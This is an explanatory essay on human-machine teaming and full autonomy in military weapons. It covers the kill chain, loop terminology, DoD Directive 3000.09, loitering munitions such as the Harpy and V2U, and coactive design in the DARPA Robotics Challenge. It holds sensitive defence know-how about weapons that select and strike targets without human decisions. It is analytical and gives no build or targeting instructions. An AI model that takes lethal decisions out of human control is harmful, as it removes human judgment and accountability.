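# Human-Machine Teaming and Full Autonomy in Military Systems

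## The steps of a military strike and the people who carry them out

In human-machine teaming, people and machines adjust to each other while they carry out a task together. In full autonomy, a machine carries out a stated function or mission without further human input once someone has activated it. The same weapon can be described both ways, because an attack consists of many separate jobs and a machine may do only some of them. Suppose that a pilot used to steer an attack drone all the way to its target, and that software now steers it over the last kilometre, which engineers call terminal guidance. Whether the drone is now autonomous or the human work has moved elsewhere depends on what the other jobs are and who does them.

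### The kill chain

Armed forces call the sequence of steps in an attack the kill chain. The American version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Sandboxx's *What is a kill chain and why it matters for modern militaries* describes it as the traditional way of striking battlefield targets. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), a manual for operations that involve several services, sets out the inputs and required outputs of each step. An Italian reservation in *AJP-3.9* (2016), NATO's targeting manual, refers to a version with an extra step, "exploit", before the assessment.

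The manual is written for a large headquarters, but smaller units have the same jobs. In an invented example, a battalion suspects that the enemy has hidden an armoured vehicle near a village road. The battalion has a reconnaissance drone with a camera and an attack drone that carries an explosive charge and destroys itself on impact. Each drone has a pilot. An analyst watches the video, a duty officer runs the operation from headquarters, and the battalion commander has the authority to approve an attack. In a very small unit, two or three people might share all these jobs.

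The reconnaissance pilot starts her search for the vehicle with a list of areas to search and the kinds of target that matter to the commander. She sees a shape under some branches, decides it deserves a closer look, and passes the video and a rough position to the analyst. At this stage, the Joint Chiefs call the shape an emerging target, which means the detection is good enough to evaluate but its importance is still unknown, since the shape could be a tractor.

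The analyst then has to fix the object, which means working out what it is (positive identification) and exactly where it is. He compares the outline with known vehicles, perhaps checks for radio emissions, estimates how long the vehicle is likely to stay put, and sends the identity, coordinates and time window to the duty officer. Meanwhile, the reconnaissance pilot tracks the vehicle. She decides how to keep it in view when it moves or when her battery runs low, and she reports every change. If she loses sight of it, the analyst must fix it again, and she may have to find it again first.

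"Target" is the step of deciding whether and how to attack, and it requires the most checking. The duty officer receives the vehicle's location and identity, along with the restrictions that apply: the law of war, the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may fire), the list of places the force must not strike, and the boundaries of neighbouring units. He and the staff confirm that the vehicle fits the commander's guidance, estimate the likely harm to civilians, clear the airspace and propose a weapon. The commander approves or refuses the attack. If the commander approves, the duty officer passes on the target and the chosen means of attack. This step can take a long time, as the Joint Chiefs acknowledge, although staff may start on it while the earlier steps are still under way.

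The attack pilot receives the order to engage and, as the manual emphasizes, must also understand it. He launches, flies towards the vehicle and keeps checking that the scene still matches the order. If a school bus pulls up alongside, he can break off. Terminal guidance comes at the very end of this step. After the impact, the analyst assesses the result, starting with whether the charge hit and what damage is visible, and reports to the duty officer. A confirmed miss may justify an immediate second attack. Otherwise, the Joint Chiefs advise against recommending another strike based only on an initial assessment.

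A human link is a point in this sequence where the process cannot continue until a person acts or decides. The commander's approval and the launch are both human links. The pilot's steering over the last kilometre was another, since the drone would have missed without it. Terminal guidance, which steers the drone automatically, removes that link but not the commander's approval. The Joint Chiefs say that the find, fix, track and assess steps rely heavily on sensors and intelligence, while target and engage rely heavily on labour, forces and decisions. Terminal guidance removes a small part of the engage step and none of the checking that precedes it.

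### Work before the launch and after the impact

People do a good deal of work outside the six steps. Someone decided that vehicles on this road were worth attacking, and someone set the limits. Planners then matched targets to what was available. According to the Joint Chiefs, this means considering the maintenance status of equipment, damage from earlier missions, the supply of operators and munitions, the location of stockpiles, and the weather. Planners also estimate the chance that a weapon will reach its target, accounting for both mechanical breakdown and enemy defences.

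In the battalion, a technician charges the attack drone's batteries, fits an explosive charge that a driver brought forward the night before, and tests the radio. If the technician has only one working drone, the commander has to choose between using it on this vehicle and saving it for the next. After the strike, analysts assess the damage, judge how well the charge worked, look for harm to civilians and recommend whether to attack again. Their findings shape the next day's plan.

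Armed forces want fewer steps in a strike to depend on people because jamming can cut the signal between a pilot and a drone, and because some attacks come too fast for human operators (CNAS, *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, 2015). Crews are also scarce and exposed to danger. *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (Scharre, 2015) lists a lower demand for personnel among the benefits of autonomy, and *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (Nurkin and Siegel, 2023) describes cheap uncrewed aircraft that fly ahead and take the risk in place of people.

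### In, on and out of the loop

A person's place in such a process is usually described as in, on or out of the loop. As CNAS, a Washington think tank, defines these terms, a machine with a human in the loop does something, then stops and waits for a person to act before it continues. With a human on the loop, the machine goes ahead without waiting, but a person can intervene to stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the idea to a 1965 review for NASA that sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without.

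The definitions are hard to apply to a whole weapon because all three labels can apply during a single flight, depending on the decision and on whether the radio link works. With the battalion's attack drone with terminal guidance, the commander is in the loop for the choice of vehicle, because the drone does not launch until she approves. Over the last kilometre, the software steers without waiting for anyone. The pilot is on the loop for this final approach if he still has a video signal and an abort button, and out of the loop if a jammer has cut the signal.

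Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) makes the same point with the AMRAAM, a missile that entered American service in 1991. A fighter pilot picks up an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and fires. The missile flies to a set volume of airspace, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. The human is in the loop if the loop includes the decision to fire, but not if it covers only the interception.

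Newer aircraft make the boundary harder to draw. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed "loyal wingmen" to fly with crewed fighters, and in 2022 Frank Kendall, then its civilian head, compared the pilot to someone calling plays for a team. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, asks where that puts the pilot. The pilot could be described as on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general whom DiNapoli cites, counts a person who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. People could therefore agree on every fact about the aircraft and still label the pilot's role differently.

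DiNapoli also objects that the phrases set no standard for the quality of human involvement, so a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on counts as much as one who understands what the machine is doing. He adds that they draw attention to the moment of use and away from the people who designed and tested the system. He wants the US Department of Defense to stop evaluating AI in these terms. His examples don't seem to justify going that far, and he himself allows that loops may be useful for describing a single, isolated decision. CNAS proposes a more workable rule, which is to name the task first, then ask who does it, who watches and who can stop it.

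Loose use of the phrase "human in the loop" has consequences outside academic debate. According to Providence, American defence officials have often reassured audiences that policy always keeps a human in the loop, although the only such commitment concerns nuclear weapons.

### Command and control

Soldiers use a different pair of words, command and control, for the relation between someone who gives orders and whoever carries them out. In the Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024), command is the lawful authority that a commander has over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment. It brings responsibility and accountability, and the commander uses it to decide and lead. Control is authority over part of the activities of other units, including the responsibility for seeing that they carry out orders. It works through direction, feedback, information and communication. In *Meaningful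 Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) write that command includes the tasks of leadership, while control concentrates on execution.

The battalion commander exercises command when she decides that the unit will attack vehicles on the village road, accepts the risk and answers for the outcome. She exercises control mostly through her staff, as when the duty officer follows the drone's progress, compares it with the plan and diverts it. The attack pilot also exercises control by steering with the stick, but in the engineering sense, which is much narrower than the military one. People who confuse the two senses can easily assume that a commander who no longer steers a weapon has given up command of it.

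Effective command still needs control, according to the US Army's manual on the subject, *ADP 6-0* (2019). The manual describes control as working in both directions, with subordinates reporting back and commanders changing their plans. The amount of control varies, however. The Australian Defence Force tells its commanders to assume that the enemy will disrupt their communications, and cites submarines as units that rarely receive direction. Commanders have long had to lead people they could not always contact. Under the Australian doctrine, a commander may delegate authority to a subordinate but remains answerable for the mission.

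### Teaming, command and full autonomy in the same attack

Definitions of human-machine teaming differ mainly in breadth. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018) refers to "the effective integration of humans and machines into our war fighting systems". Nurkin and Siegel list four elements: humans, machines, their interactions, and the interfaces between them. They count software with no physical body as a machine, such as programs that tag objects in surveillance video. Nearly any modern weapon with a screen would meet definitions this broad. RUSI's *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, a guide from a British defence institute, describes the teams as interdependent. This comes closer to what distinguishes a team from a person using a tool, which is that the human and the machine each adjust to what the other is doing during the task.

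In the attack on the vehicle, the pilot and the drone's software work as a team. When the software loses the vehicle behind a row of trees, it alerts the pilot, who moves the drone to a clearer angle. The software then detects two vehicles, the pilot marks the one the commander approved, and the software adjusts its approach. Neither could have finished the flight in the same way alone. An officer and a program can also work as a team at headquarters, sorting through reports together. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Concept Information Note 4 Decision Making* (2024) justifies this kind of teaming on the grounds that data now arrive in quantities and at speeds that people cannot handle unaided.

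Command requires less exchange between person and machine. A person sets the purpose and the limits, and the machine chooses the method. This is modeled on the mission order, which by the US Army's definition states the result subordinates should achieve and lets them decide how to achieve it. The duty officer might enter the approved vehicle, a deadline of six in the morning, a zone over the village that the drone must not cross, and an instruction to turn back if anyone is standing nearby. The software picks the route, the height and the angle of attack. The officer can watch, change the limits or recall the drone while the signal lasts, but the plan does not depend on his doing so.

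A machine is fully autonomous in a particular function if it performs that function without human input after activation. The drone that steers itself over the last kilometre is fully autonomous only in terminal guidance. Another drone might leave with a description of armoured vehicles and a square on the map, search the square, pick a vehicle and strike it. That drone is fully autonomous in selecting and attacking targets, which is the function the official American definition of an autonomous weapon is based on. The duty officer might also give a drone its purpose and limits before it flies beyond radio range. That drone starts under command and is fully autonomous for the rest of the flight.

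Even with the searching drone, people choose the square, write the description, load the charge and decide to launch, and someone must find out afterwards what it hit. Scharre insists that a machine out of contact is still on a mission that humans chose, working within limits that humans set. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that as autonomy increases, people generally go from making decisions to supervising them, and then their influence shifts to design, programming and authorization, where it is harder to tell whose decision produced a given result. The paper has no measurements to support this argument, but it fits the battalion's case. With terminal guidance, the pilot must aim earlier, marking the right vehicle from farther away, and may get no chance to correct a mistake.

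Not all of the human work moves to an earlier stage, however. In the ordinary attack, the analyst looked at one particular vehicle and the commander approved a strike on it. When the searching drone leaves, she approves strikes on a kind of vehicle in a certain place, and no person decides whether to attack the one under the branches. CNAS treats the decision to attack a particular target as the task that passes from human to machine in an autonomous weapon. Writing a careful description beforehand is also human work, but it is a different job, and the person doing it has not seen whether the shape under the branches is a tractor.

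## What full autonomy means and which systems have it

People use the word "autonomous" both for what a weapon can do without a human and for what it is allowed to do, and many disagreements about which weapons have full autonomy begin with that double meaning. The battalion's searching drone selects and attacks targets with full autonomy, but it may do both badly. A battalion can let a drone choose targets before the drone can tell a tank from a tractor, or insist on steering a drone that would have found the tank on its own.

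### What a machine can do and what people let it do

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013), distinguish two meanings of autonomy. "Self-sufficiency" is a machine's ability to take care of itself, and "self-directedness" is its freedom from outside control. Increasing one does not increase the other, so they draw the two as the sides of a square and name the problem designers face in each corner.

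When a machine can do little alone and people give it little freedom, it burdens its operator. If the battalion's reconnaissance pilot has to hold her drone steady in the wind, follow the road by eye and land by hand, she has little attention left to look for shapes under branches. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, relieving people of this kind of work is a major reason for making machines more capable.

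NASA's early Mars rovers could do more on their own than NASA allowed. A large team of engineers managed them closely because a failure would have been so costly. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. Holding a machine back is a mistake only if the machine is good enough to do more, and people often have to decide before they know whether it is.

Over-trust is the opposite error, giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. A machine's self-sufficiency always depends on the place and the task. For example, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, pointed out in 2026 that an image-recognition model trained on overhead pictures of Houston would do badly over Russia or Germany, where the land looks different. If the battalion's searching drone used such a model, letting it strike whatever it recognized near a German village would be over-trust, even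 if the drone had a perfect record in Texas.

Things can go wrong even when a machine is capable and has enough freedom to use its abilities. Suppose fog covers the drone's square and the drone sensibly moves to the next one without telling anyone. The duty officer thinks the next square is empty and sends another drone there, and both drones attack the same vehicle. David Woods, a co-author of the article, calls this "strong silent automation". He and his colleagues conclude that people must be able to see what a highly capable machine is doing and predict what it will do next. That seems right wherever other people's work depends on the machine's, as it does over a crowded battlefield, but it matters less for a lone drone over open sea.

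### Levels of automation

Military planners have often used a single scale instead, running from complete human control to complete machine control. The best-known version has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people control underwater vehicles remotely. At level 1, the person does everything. The computer lists the options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3, and recommends one at level 4. At level 5, it carries out its recommendation if a person approves, and at level 6, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. It acts first and informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it judges that it should at level 9. At level 10, it decides everything and ignores the person.

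The scale works well for describing one decision at one moment. If software proposes a vehicle as a target and the battalion commander says yes, the decision to strike sits in the middle of the scale. The scale became a problem when the American armed services turned it into a development plan, with each level a milestone on the way to the next. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US secretary of defense independent advice, recommended that the Pentagon abandon the levels. The Board's task force had reviewed many of the studies of autonomy levels that the Pentagon had paid for.

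Its main objection is that a mission consists of many functions, some simultaneous, and that people and computers may divide each one differently. The attack drone can therefore be at several levels within the same few seconds, just as all three loop labels can apply to it during one flight. A planner who writes that it "operates at level six" has either described only one function or taken some kind of average, and an engineer cannot tell from either what to build.

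The Defense Science Board also thought the scale made engineers concentrate on the computer alone. Engineers added functions to reach a given level and neglected the displays operators needed to see whether the machine was still pursuing the mission's priorities, so extra staff had to fill the gaps. The Board drew on briefings, site visits and earlier studies, so this is expert judgment rather than a measured effect. The objection about simultaneous functions is stronger because it doesn't depend on what happened in particular programmes.

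Bradshaw and colleagues largely agree with the Board, but add that the levels do not always form a proper order. A closely managed Mars rover has more ability but less freedom than a poor image recognizer with permission to fire, so a single scale cannot rank them well.

The Board wanted designers to set aside levels and work out which thinking the computer does and which people do at each rank, from vehicle operator to mission commander. Designers would also consider how that division changes during a mission and what trade-offs the design makes. For example, a program that finds the best plan for expected conditions may cope badly with a surprise. The Board still supported autonomy, and thought the armed forces made too little use of automatic landing, route planning and automatic return to base after a lost signal.

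### The American definition of an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can also do this, but it is designed so that a person can step in and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as having a human out of the loop, supervised ones a human on the loop, and semi-autonomous ones a human in the loop. It also refers to the out-of-the-loop category as "full autonomy".

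The battalion's attack drone with terminal guidance is semi-autonomous because the commander chose the vehicle, while the searching drone is autonomous. The distinction depends on what the directive counts as a specific target group, which can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous if the commander approves an attack on the three vehicles now parked behind a barn, but autonomous if she approves an attack on any armoured vehicle of a certain type in the square, even if the same drone runs the same software and hits the same vehicle.

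The test therefore covers one function, choosing and attacking targets. The directive does not cover an unarmed reconnaissance drone, even if it completes its whole flight with no human input. It also does not cover landmines, which explode without anyone's approval. The Congressional Research Service notes that the definitions depend on the operator's role in target decisions, not on how sophisticated the weapon is.

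The wording still mixes up ability and permission. A weapon is autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets, but semi-autonomous if people intend it to engage only targets an operator has chosen. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security article, uses the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, to illustrate the problem. The drone can reportedly carry out an entire mission cycle by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive said the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort. The article concludes that the armed forces operate a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one.

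Even if operators habitually confirm each target, the Altius's category may depend on whether it has a mode meant to work without that confirmation. Under the directive, a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes generally needs the same senior approval as an autonomous weapon. An outsider cannot easily find out whether the Altius has such a mode.

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, although many news reports have said it does. Governments have not agreed on a definition in international talks, so whether a country "has no fully autonomous weapons" depends on whose definition the speaker is using.

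### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, and analysts disagreed about how much of it needed to change. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials are overlooking autonomy in headquarters software. They point out that the directive's test concerns what a system does, not what it is made of. Software at headquarters can already combine sensor feeds, assign targets and work out when to strike, and they expect it to do so soon with no person in the loop. They would therefore extend the definition to any agent that can select and engage targets by itself, including software that commands a munition.

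Just Security proposes keeping the categories and clarifying their boundaries. In its example, reconnaissance aircraft detect a formation of tanks, and a brigade launches a swarm of drones against it 20 minutes later. The formation counts as a specific target group, so the weapon appears semi-autonomous. But the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive, and nobody has specified whether the drones may search for individual tanks presumed to have belonged to the formation. If they do, they are making judgments that the brigade's approval did not clearly cover.

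CSIS has found an ambiguity in the directive. If software spots the battalion's vehicle, chooses a drone and sends it to attack without a person's approval, the drone does not appear to be autonomous, because it does not select the target. It cannot be semi-autonomous either, because the directive requires an operator, defined as a person, to select a semi-autonomous weapon's targets. The drone and the software together do pass the test for an autonomous weapon. The classification therefore depends on whether the term "weapon system" includes the software, and the directive refers readers to a separate military dictionary for that term. Adding a sentence to the directive might be enough to resolve the ambiguity.

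Bondar and Mande also go beyond their own definition when they write that the directive would then cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That description arguably covers a program that schedules ammunition deliveries and one that flags vehicles for an analyst to check. Neither program selects and engages a target, so a category that included both would no longer single out the systems that concern CSIS.

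The two proposals are more similar than their titles suggest. Just Security also asks how to classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation, and accepts that autonomy may become a property of a network of connected machines more than of any one weapon.

### One function, one mission or a whole force

Full autonomy can cover a single function, such as terminal guidance, or one mission, in which the machine does everything from launch until the stated task is finished. A whole force would be fully autonomous only if machines also chose the missions, supplied and repaired each other, and learned from what went wrong.

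The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target, then destroys itself on impact. Since the early 1990s it has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radars without an operator choosing each one. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's test, which makes it fully autonomous in that function. It is also fully autonomous over a mission if the mission is to destroy a radar that transmits in a given area. That task is narrow, since a working radar reveals its position by transmitting. Bradshaw and colleagues observe that even a thermostat can seem autonomous if people constrain its task tightly enough, and the Harpy can operate independently partly because its task is so constrained.

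Russia deployed a much newer loitering munition, the V2U, in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous. According to Just Security, it can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and engage targets where an operator has no radio control. If those reports are right, it is fully autonomous in selecting and engaging targets, and perhaps over a whole mission. A drone that recognizes targets by appearance can also make mistakes in more ways than a drone that follows a radar signal. The reports describe what the V2U can do but not how often it finds the right target.

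CSIS says of such drones that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", where "edge" means on the drone itself rather than in software at headquarters. It also says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Much of the apparent conflict comes from a difference in scope. Bondar and Mande's standard for end-to-end autonomy covers a whole mission, in which the drone takes a goal and works out the rest, including planning its route, navigating without GPS, identifying the target and choosing how to strike it. Russia's systems could fall short of that standard and still be "fully autonomous" if the phrase refers only to selecting and engaging targets, as in the directive.

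But they never say that they are changing scope, and they call the V2U fully autonomous in the same sentence that says Russia has only come closest to end-to-end autonomy. Just Security reports that the V2U can perform an end-to-end kill chain with no operator. Scope probably can't explain that difference, so the two sources seem to disagree about what the drone does. Resolving this would require evidence about real flights, such as whether people plan the route beforehand.

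Such evidence is hard for outsiders to get. In 2021 a United Nations report described the possible use of autonomous weapons, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, in Libya's civil war. Forces there used the Kargu-2 against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data link between operator and drone, and some analysts concluded that it was fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this. Without a link, nobody could intervene at that moment, but a person might have selected the target before the link went down.

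Neither CSIS nor Just Security suggests that anyone has a fully autonomous force. CSIS estimates that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone who monitors the sensors and jamming, an engineer who prepares the explosive charge, and a commander who decides on the attack. CSIS expects software to take over more of this work and eventually to make decisions along the whole kill chain. People would still have to build, load and repair the hundreds of thousands of drones that Ukraine uses each month.

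*Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new American headquarters meant to fix a purchasing system that lags behind technology. The name can mislead, because "autonomous" refers to the equipment the command will deal with, while the command itself is an organization of people.

### Whether any system is fully autonomous

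The Defense Science Board told commanders that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. Bradshaw and colleagues agree and call the term "autonomous system" a misnomer.

They argue, in part, that no machine or person can perform well in every task and situation. A thermostat works unaided, but not outdoors in Antarctica, and even a Navy SEAL relies on his team and the wider navy. This is true, but nobody needs a system that can do everything. People who call the Harpy fully autonomous do not think it could also clear a minefield. The objection no longer applies once they specify the function or mission they mean.

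The Board also argues that people supervise every system at some level, since designers set the limits within which the software acts. If design counts as human involvement, maintenance and the order to launch presumably do too. The claim would then be true of anything people build, including the Harpy, the V2U, a landmine and a thermostat, so it cannot help a commander decide whether a particular drone needs a pilot, an analyst or a radio link. It had some use as a warning in 2012, when the Board worried that commanders thought of autonomy as a computer taking uncontrolled action.

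A stricter question is whether success depends on exchange with people, either during or between missions. Exchange means that information or instructions pass between the machine and people and change what one side does next. For example, a technician might replace a drone's motor because the flight log shows that it is failing. Charging the battery does not count as exchange, because she can do it without learning anything from the drone.

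By this test, the attack drone whose pilot has to mark the right vehicle depends on exchange during the mission. The Harpy does not, and neither does the V2U if the reports are accurate. The V2U may well depend on people between missions, though. CSIS describes Russia as repeatedly revising the drone and learning from every engagement. If later versions hit more often because engineers studied the misses, some of their success comes from that exchange.

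The answer also depends on what counts as success, so someone has to state the mission first. A Harpy sent to destroy any radar that transmits in a certain area can succeed without reporting to anyone. If its mission is to open a safe route for aircraft at six in the morning, the aircrews need to know before they take off whether the radar is destroyed or just switched off.

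## Why automating one task makes people and machines depend on each other in new ways

The exchange between people and a machine often changes when the machine takes over part of the work. Suppose the battalion buys software that keeps the reconnaissance drone's camera on a moving vehicle, which the pilot used to do by hand. The commander might expect the pilot to have less to do and everything else to run as before. Researchers who study automation use the term "substitution myth" for this belief that a machine can replace a person at one task and leave the rest unchanged.

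### What the pilot did besides following the vehicle

To follow the vehicle by hand, the pilot had to watch the road around it, so she also noticed when a second vehicle joined from a side track or a family walked out of a house. She told the analyst when she thought the driver was about to turn, and she flew lower when cloud came in. Her orders were only to keep the vehicle in view, and she did the rest as a side effect of following it by hand.

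The software follows the vehicle by matching its image from one video frame to the next, which doesn't produce those side effects. Either someone else watches the rest of the picture or the battalion does without the warnings. If the pilot keeps watching, she now has to check that the software is still following the right vehicle and be ready to take over after twenty minutes of having nothing to do. The software also depends on her, because she has to mark the vehicle at the start and again whenever the software loses it. The analyst, who used to hear the pilot's guesses about the driver, now gets only the alerts that the designers thought to include.

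Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) argue in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that automating part of a task redistributes work and creates new dependencies. They note that Sheridan and Verplank, whose ten levels of automation later became a development plan, expected something similar in 1978. The pair thought computers would replace some human functions but increase the demands on others, and that people and computers would need better ways to interact.

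The myth is easy to believe because an outsider sees only that people finish sooner with the machine. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of writing an essay on a computer instead of with a pencil. The writer is usually faster, but needs different skills and has to stop when the power fails. Early automation specialists made a similar mistake when they listed what people and machines each do well, then assigned each function to one or the other. Later designers let software reassign functions during operation, depending on who was available. This was more flexible but still treated a function such as following a vehicle as the same job whether a person or a machine did it.

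### Promised benefits and observed effects

Bradshaw and colleagues use a table adapted from a 1997 handbook chapter to contrast the expected benefits of automation with what happens in practice. Automation creates new mental work, often at bad moments, even though it is supposed to free people by doing some of their work. For example, the tracking software might require the pilot to choose between two similar vehicles just as the commander wants to know who is in the village. Automation also gives people more activities to keep track of, although it is supposed to focus their attention.

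The table shows a similar pattern for knowledge. Once software follows vehicles, the pilot has to understand the software, though the battalion may have expected to need less skilled pilots. When the software hands her a problem, she may lack the context to solve it because she was not following events closely. The software may also reduce slips of the hand while adding failures of coordination, such as the pilot assuming that it is still tracking when it has stopped.

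The table gives no rates or sizes for these effects, so a commander cannot use it to determine whether a particular piece of software will save more work than it creates. It is useful as a list of things to check in a new design.

Even when automation makes a task more efficient, people may not have less to do. David Woods and Erik Hollnagel call this the law of stretched systems: "every system is stretched to operate at its capacity". Any improvement leads an organization to work faster or more intensively. In the battalion, the duty officer sees that the pilot has time to spare and gives her a second drone to watch. She is as busy as before and knows less about each vehicle.

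This "law" is only a tendency, since the duty officer could let the pilot rest. If he gives her a second drone instead, the battalion can watch two vehicles with one pilot, which may be what it wanted. The tendency mainly undermines plans that count the same saving twice, once as extra output and once as fewer staff. Bradshaw and colleagues criticize a US Navy programme that began with the belief that more capable machines would allow smaller crews on large ships, but they give no figures on how those crews fared. They also accept that minimizing human involvement can make sense for some jobs, such as some factory work.

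### Needing help and being able to use it

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turns this criticism into a design method. Designers first identify how people and machines rely on each other during a task, then shape both the machine's abilities and the operator's controls around those dependencies.

The method separates needing help from being able to use it. A machine needs help if it lacks the capacity to do something competently alone. Capacity includes knowledge, skills and resources such as time and battery power, and is close to self-sufficiency in Bradshaw's square. But a drone that cannot tell a tractor from a tank does not benefit from an expert at headquarters unless it can send her a picture, wait for her answer and act on it. Designers have to build that relationship, and it can create new needs. For example, a guide dog finds a safe path for a blind person,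 who now has to tell the dog where to go.

Johnson and colleagues call a dependency hard if the work cannot go on without help, and soft if help only makes the work better. A robot that cannot lift a heavy box alone has a hard dependency on a helper. Soft help includes telling a teammate about a delay, warning them to watch their step, or mentioning that it has started to rain. Nobody had listed the pilot's remarks about the driver because they were soft help. The researchers' impression is that great teams often differ from good ones in how they handle soft dependencies, though they offer no measurements of this.

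To support either kind of dependency, a designer has to meet three requirements:

- Observability: each party can see what it needs to know about the other's condition, the task and the surroundings.
- Predictability: each party acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it.
- Directability: each party can influence what the other does, through an order, a suggestion or a warning.

A robot that the engineer Terrence Fong described in 2001 shows how these requirements follow from one decision about who helps whom. The robot could steer around obstacles but was unreliable at judging whether it could drive through them, so Fong let a person help it judge. The person had to see the obstacle, so the robot sent a photograph to a handheld device (observability). The robot had to ask whenever it was unsure, so the person could rely on being asked (predictability). The person's yes or no had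 to change the robot's route (directability). If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

Johnson and colleagues tell designers to provide only enough of each to support the help they have chosen to allow, since an operator with too many displays may miss the one that matters.

### Filling in an interdependence table

The main tool of coactive design is an interdependence analysis table. The designer breaks the task into parts and lists the capacities each part requires. She then sets out the possible team arrangements, with one party performing the part and the others supporting, and rates each party by colour.

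For the performer, green means able to do the task, yellow means able but not fully reliable, orange means some ability but not enough, and red means no ability. For a supporter, green means that help would make the work more efficient, yellow means that it would make the work more reliable, orange means that help is essential, and red means that the supporter cannot help. The designer then looks for places where one party is weak and another can help, and works out what each has to see, predict and direct.

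The table below applies a simplified version to the battalion's tracking task. It uses words instead of colours, and its ratings are invented. A full version would also cover the analyst and the arrangement in which the pilot follows the vehicle and the software supports her.

| Part of the task | Pilot alone, before | Software, after | What the pilot's help adds, after | What the help requires |
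|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the camera on a vehicle in the open | Able, not fully reliable | Able | Nothing | Nothing |
| Find the vehicle again after it passes behind trees | Able, not fully reliable | Able, not fully reliable | Reliability | A warning before the software loses the vehicle, pictures of the likely candidates, and a way to mark the right one |
| Notice people approaching the vehicle | Able | Unable | Essential | A wide view alongside the close-up, and a way to move the camera |
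| Leave before the battery runs low | Able | Able | Efficiency | A display of the planned departure time, and a way to change it |

If the software replaced the pilot, the battalion would lose her ability to spot people approaching. A planner who looked only at the table's top row would miss this and conclude that the software could replace her. Before automation, the table might not have included a row about people approaching, because the pilot saw them anyway while she followed the vehicle.

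The method can rate only the parts of a task that someone has listed, and side effects are easy to leave out. Johnson and colleagues partly address this weakness by telling designers to revise the table whenever they change the system, because a new feature can remove help that used to be available.

### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

IHMC used the method in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots that ran from 2012 to 2015. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, wanted people without expert training to be able to supervise robots over slow, delayed or intermittent communication links.

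The first round, in June 2013, took place in simulation. More than twenty teams controlled a virtual humanoid robot called Atlas through three kinds of task. It had to walk through mud, hills and debris; connect a hose and open a valve; and drive a car and climb out of it. Each team had five 30-minute attempts at each task. To encourage teams to make their robots more autonomous, DARPA delayed the signals by at least half a second and ranked teams partly on how little data they used. IHMC sent more data, and accepted the penalty, so that its operator could take part in the work.

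Johnson and colleagues describe how they divided the hose task. No operator could keep the robot balanced with a half-second delay, so the robot had to walk by itself, and the team worked hard to make its walking reliable. The robot could not recognize the hose, but the operator easily could, so he placed a virtual hose over the real one in a three-dimensional model of the scene. The robot used the virtual hose to plan its steps. When the robot's estimate of its position drifted, the virtual hose slid away from the real one on the screen, and the operator dragged it back. He did this 34 times over the five attempts.

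Neither the operator nor the robot could position the hand with complete reliability, so IHMC let both of them do it. The operator dragged a virtual arm to where he wanted the real one, and the virtual arm turned red if the robot could not reach that position. He used this method for 99% of his arm commands and moved individual joints for the rest. Joint control was a crude fallback the team had kept, and without it IHMC would have failed three of the five attempts.

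The team also tried to automate the grasp completely by recording a successful sequence of movements and having the robot play it back. This often failed because the robot could not check whether it had hold of the hose, and the playback gave the operator no chance to check either. The engineers then made the playback pause between steps and show the next movement. This let the operator see a failure coming, but he could only stop and record the sequence again. Finally, they let him change, repeat or skip a step. In the competition, only half of the recordings ran without intervention, and 8 out of 50 failed to do their job, though the operator recovered from all eight failures.

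IHMC won the round with 52 of 60 points, and the next team scored 39. That margin is weak evidence for coactive design, because the teams also differed in software, skill and preparation, and the method's inventors were part of the winning team. They acknowledge that a creative designer could have thought of the same features without the method. The story of the recordings is more persuasive, because the robot and the task stayed the same while the team restored the operator's ability to see, predict and direct.

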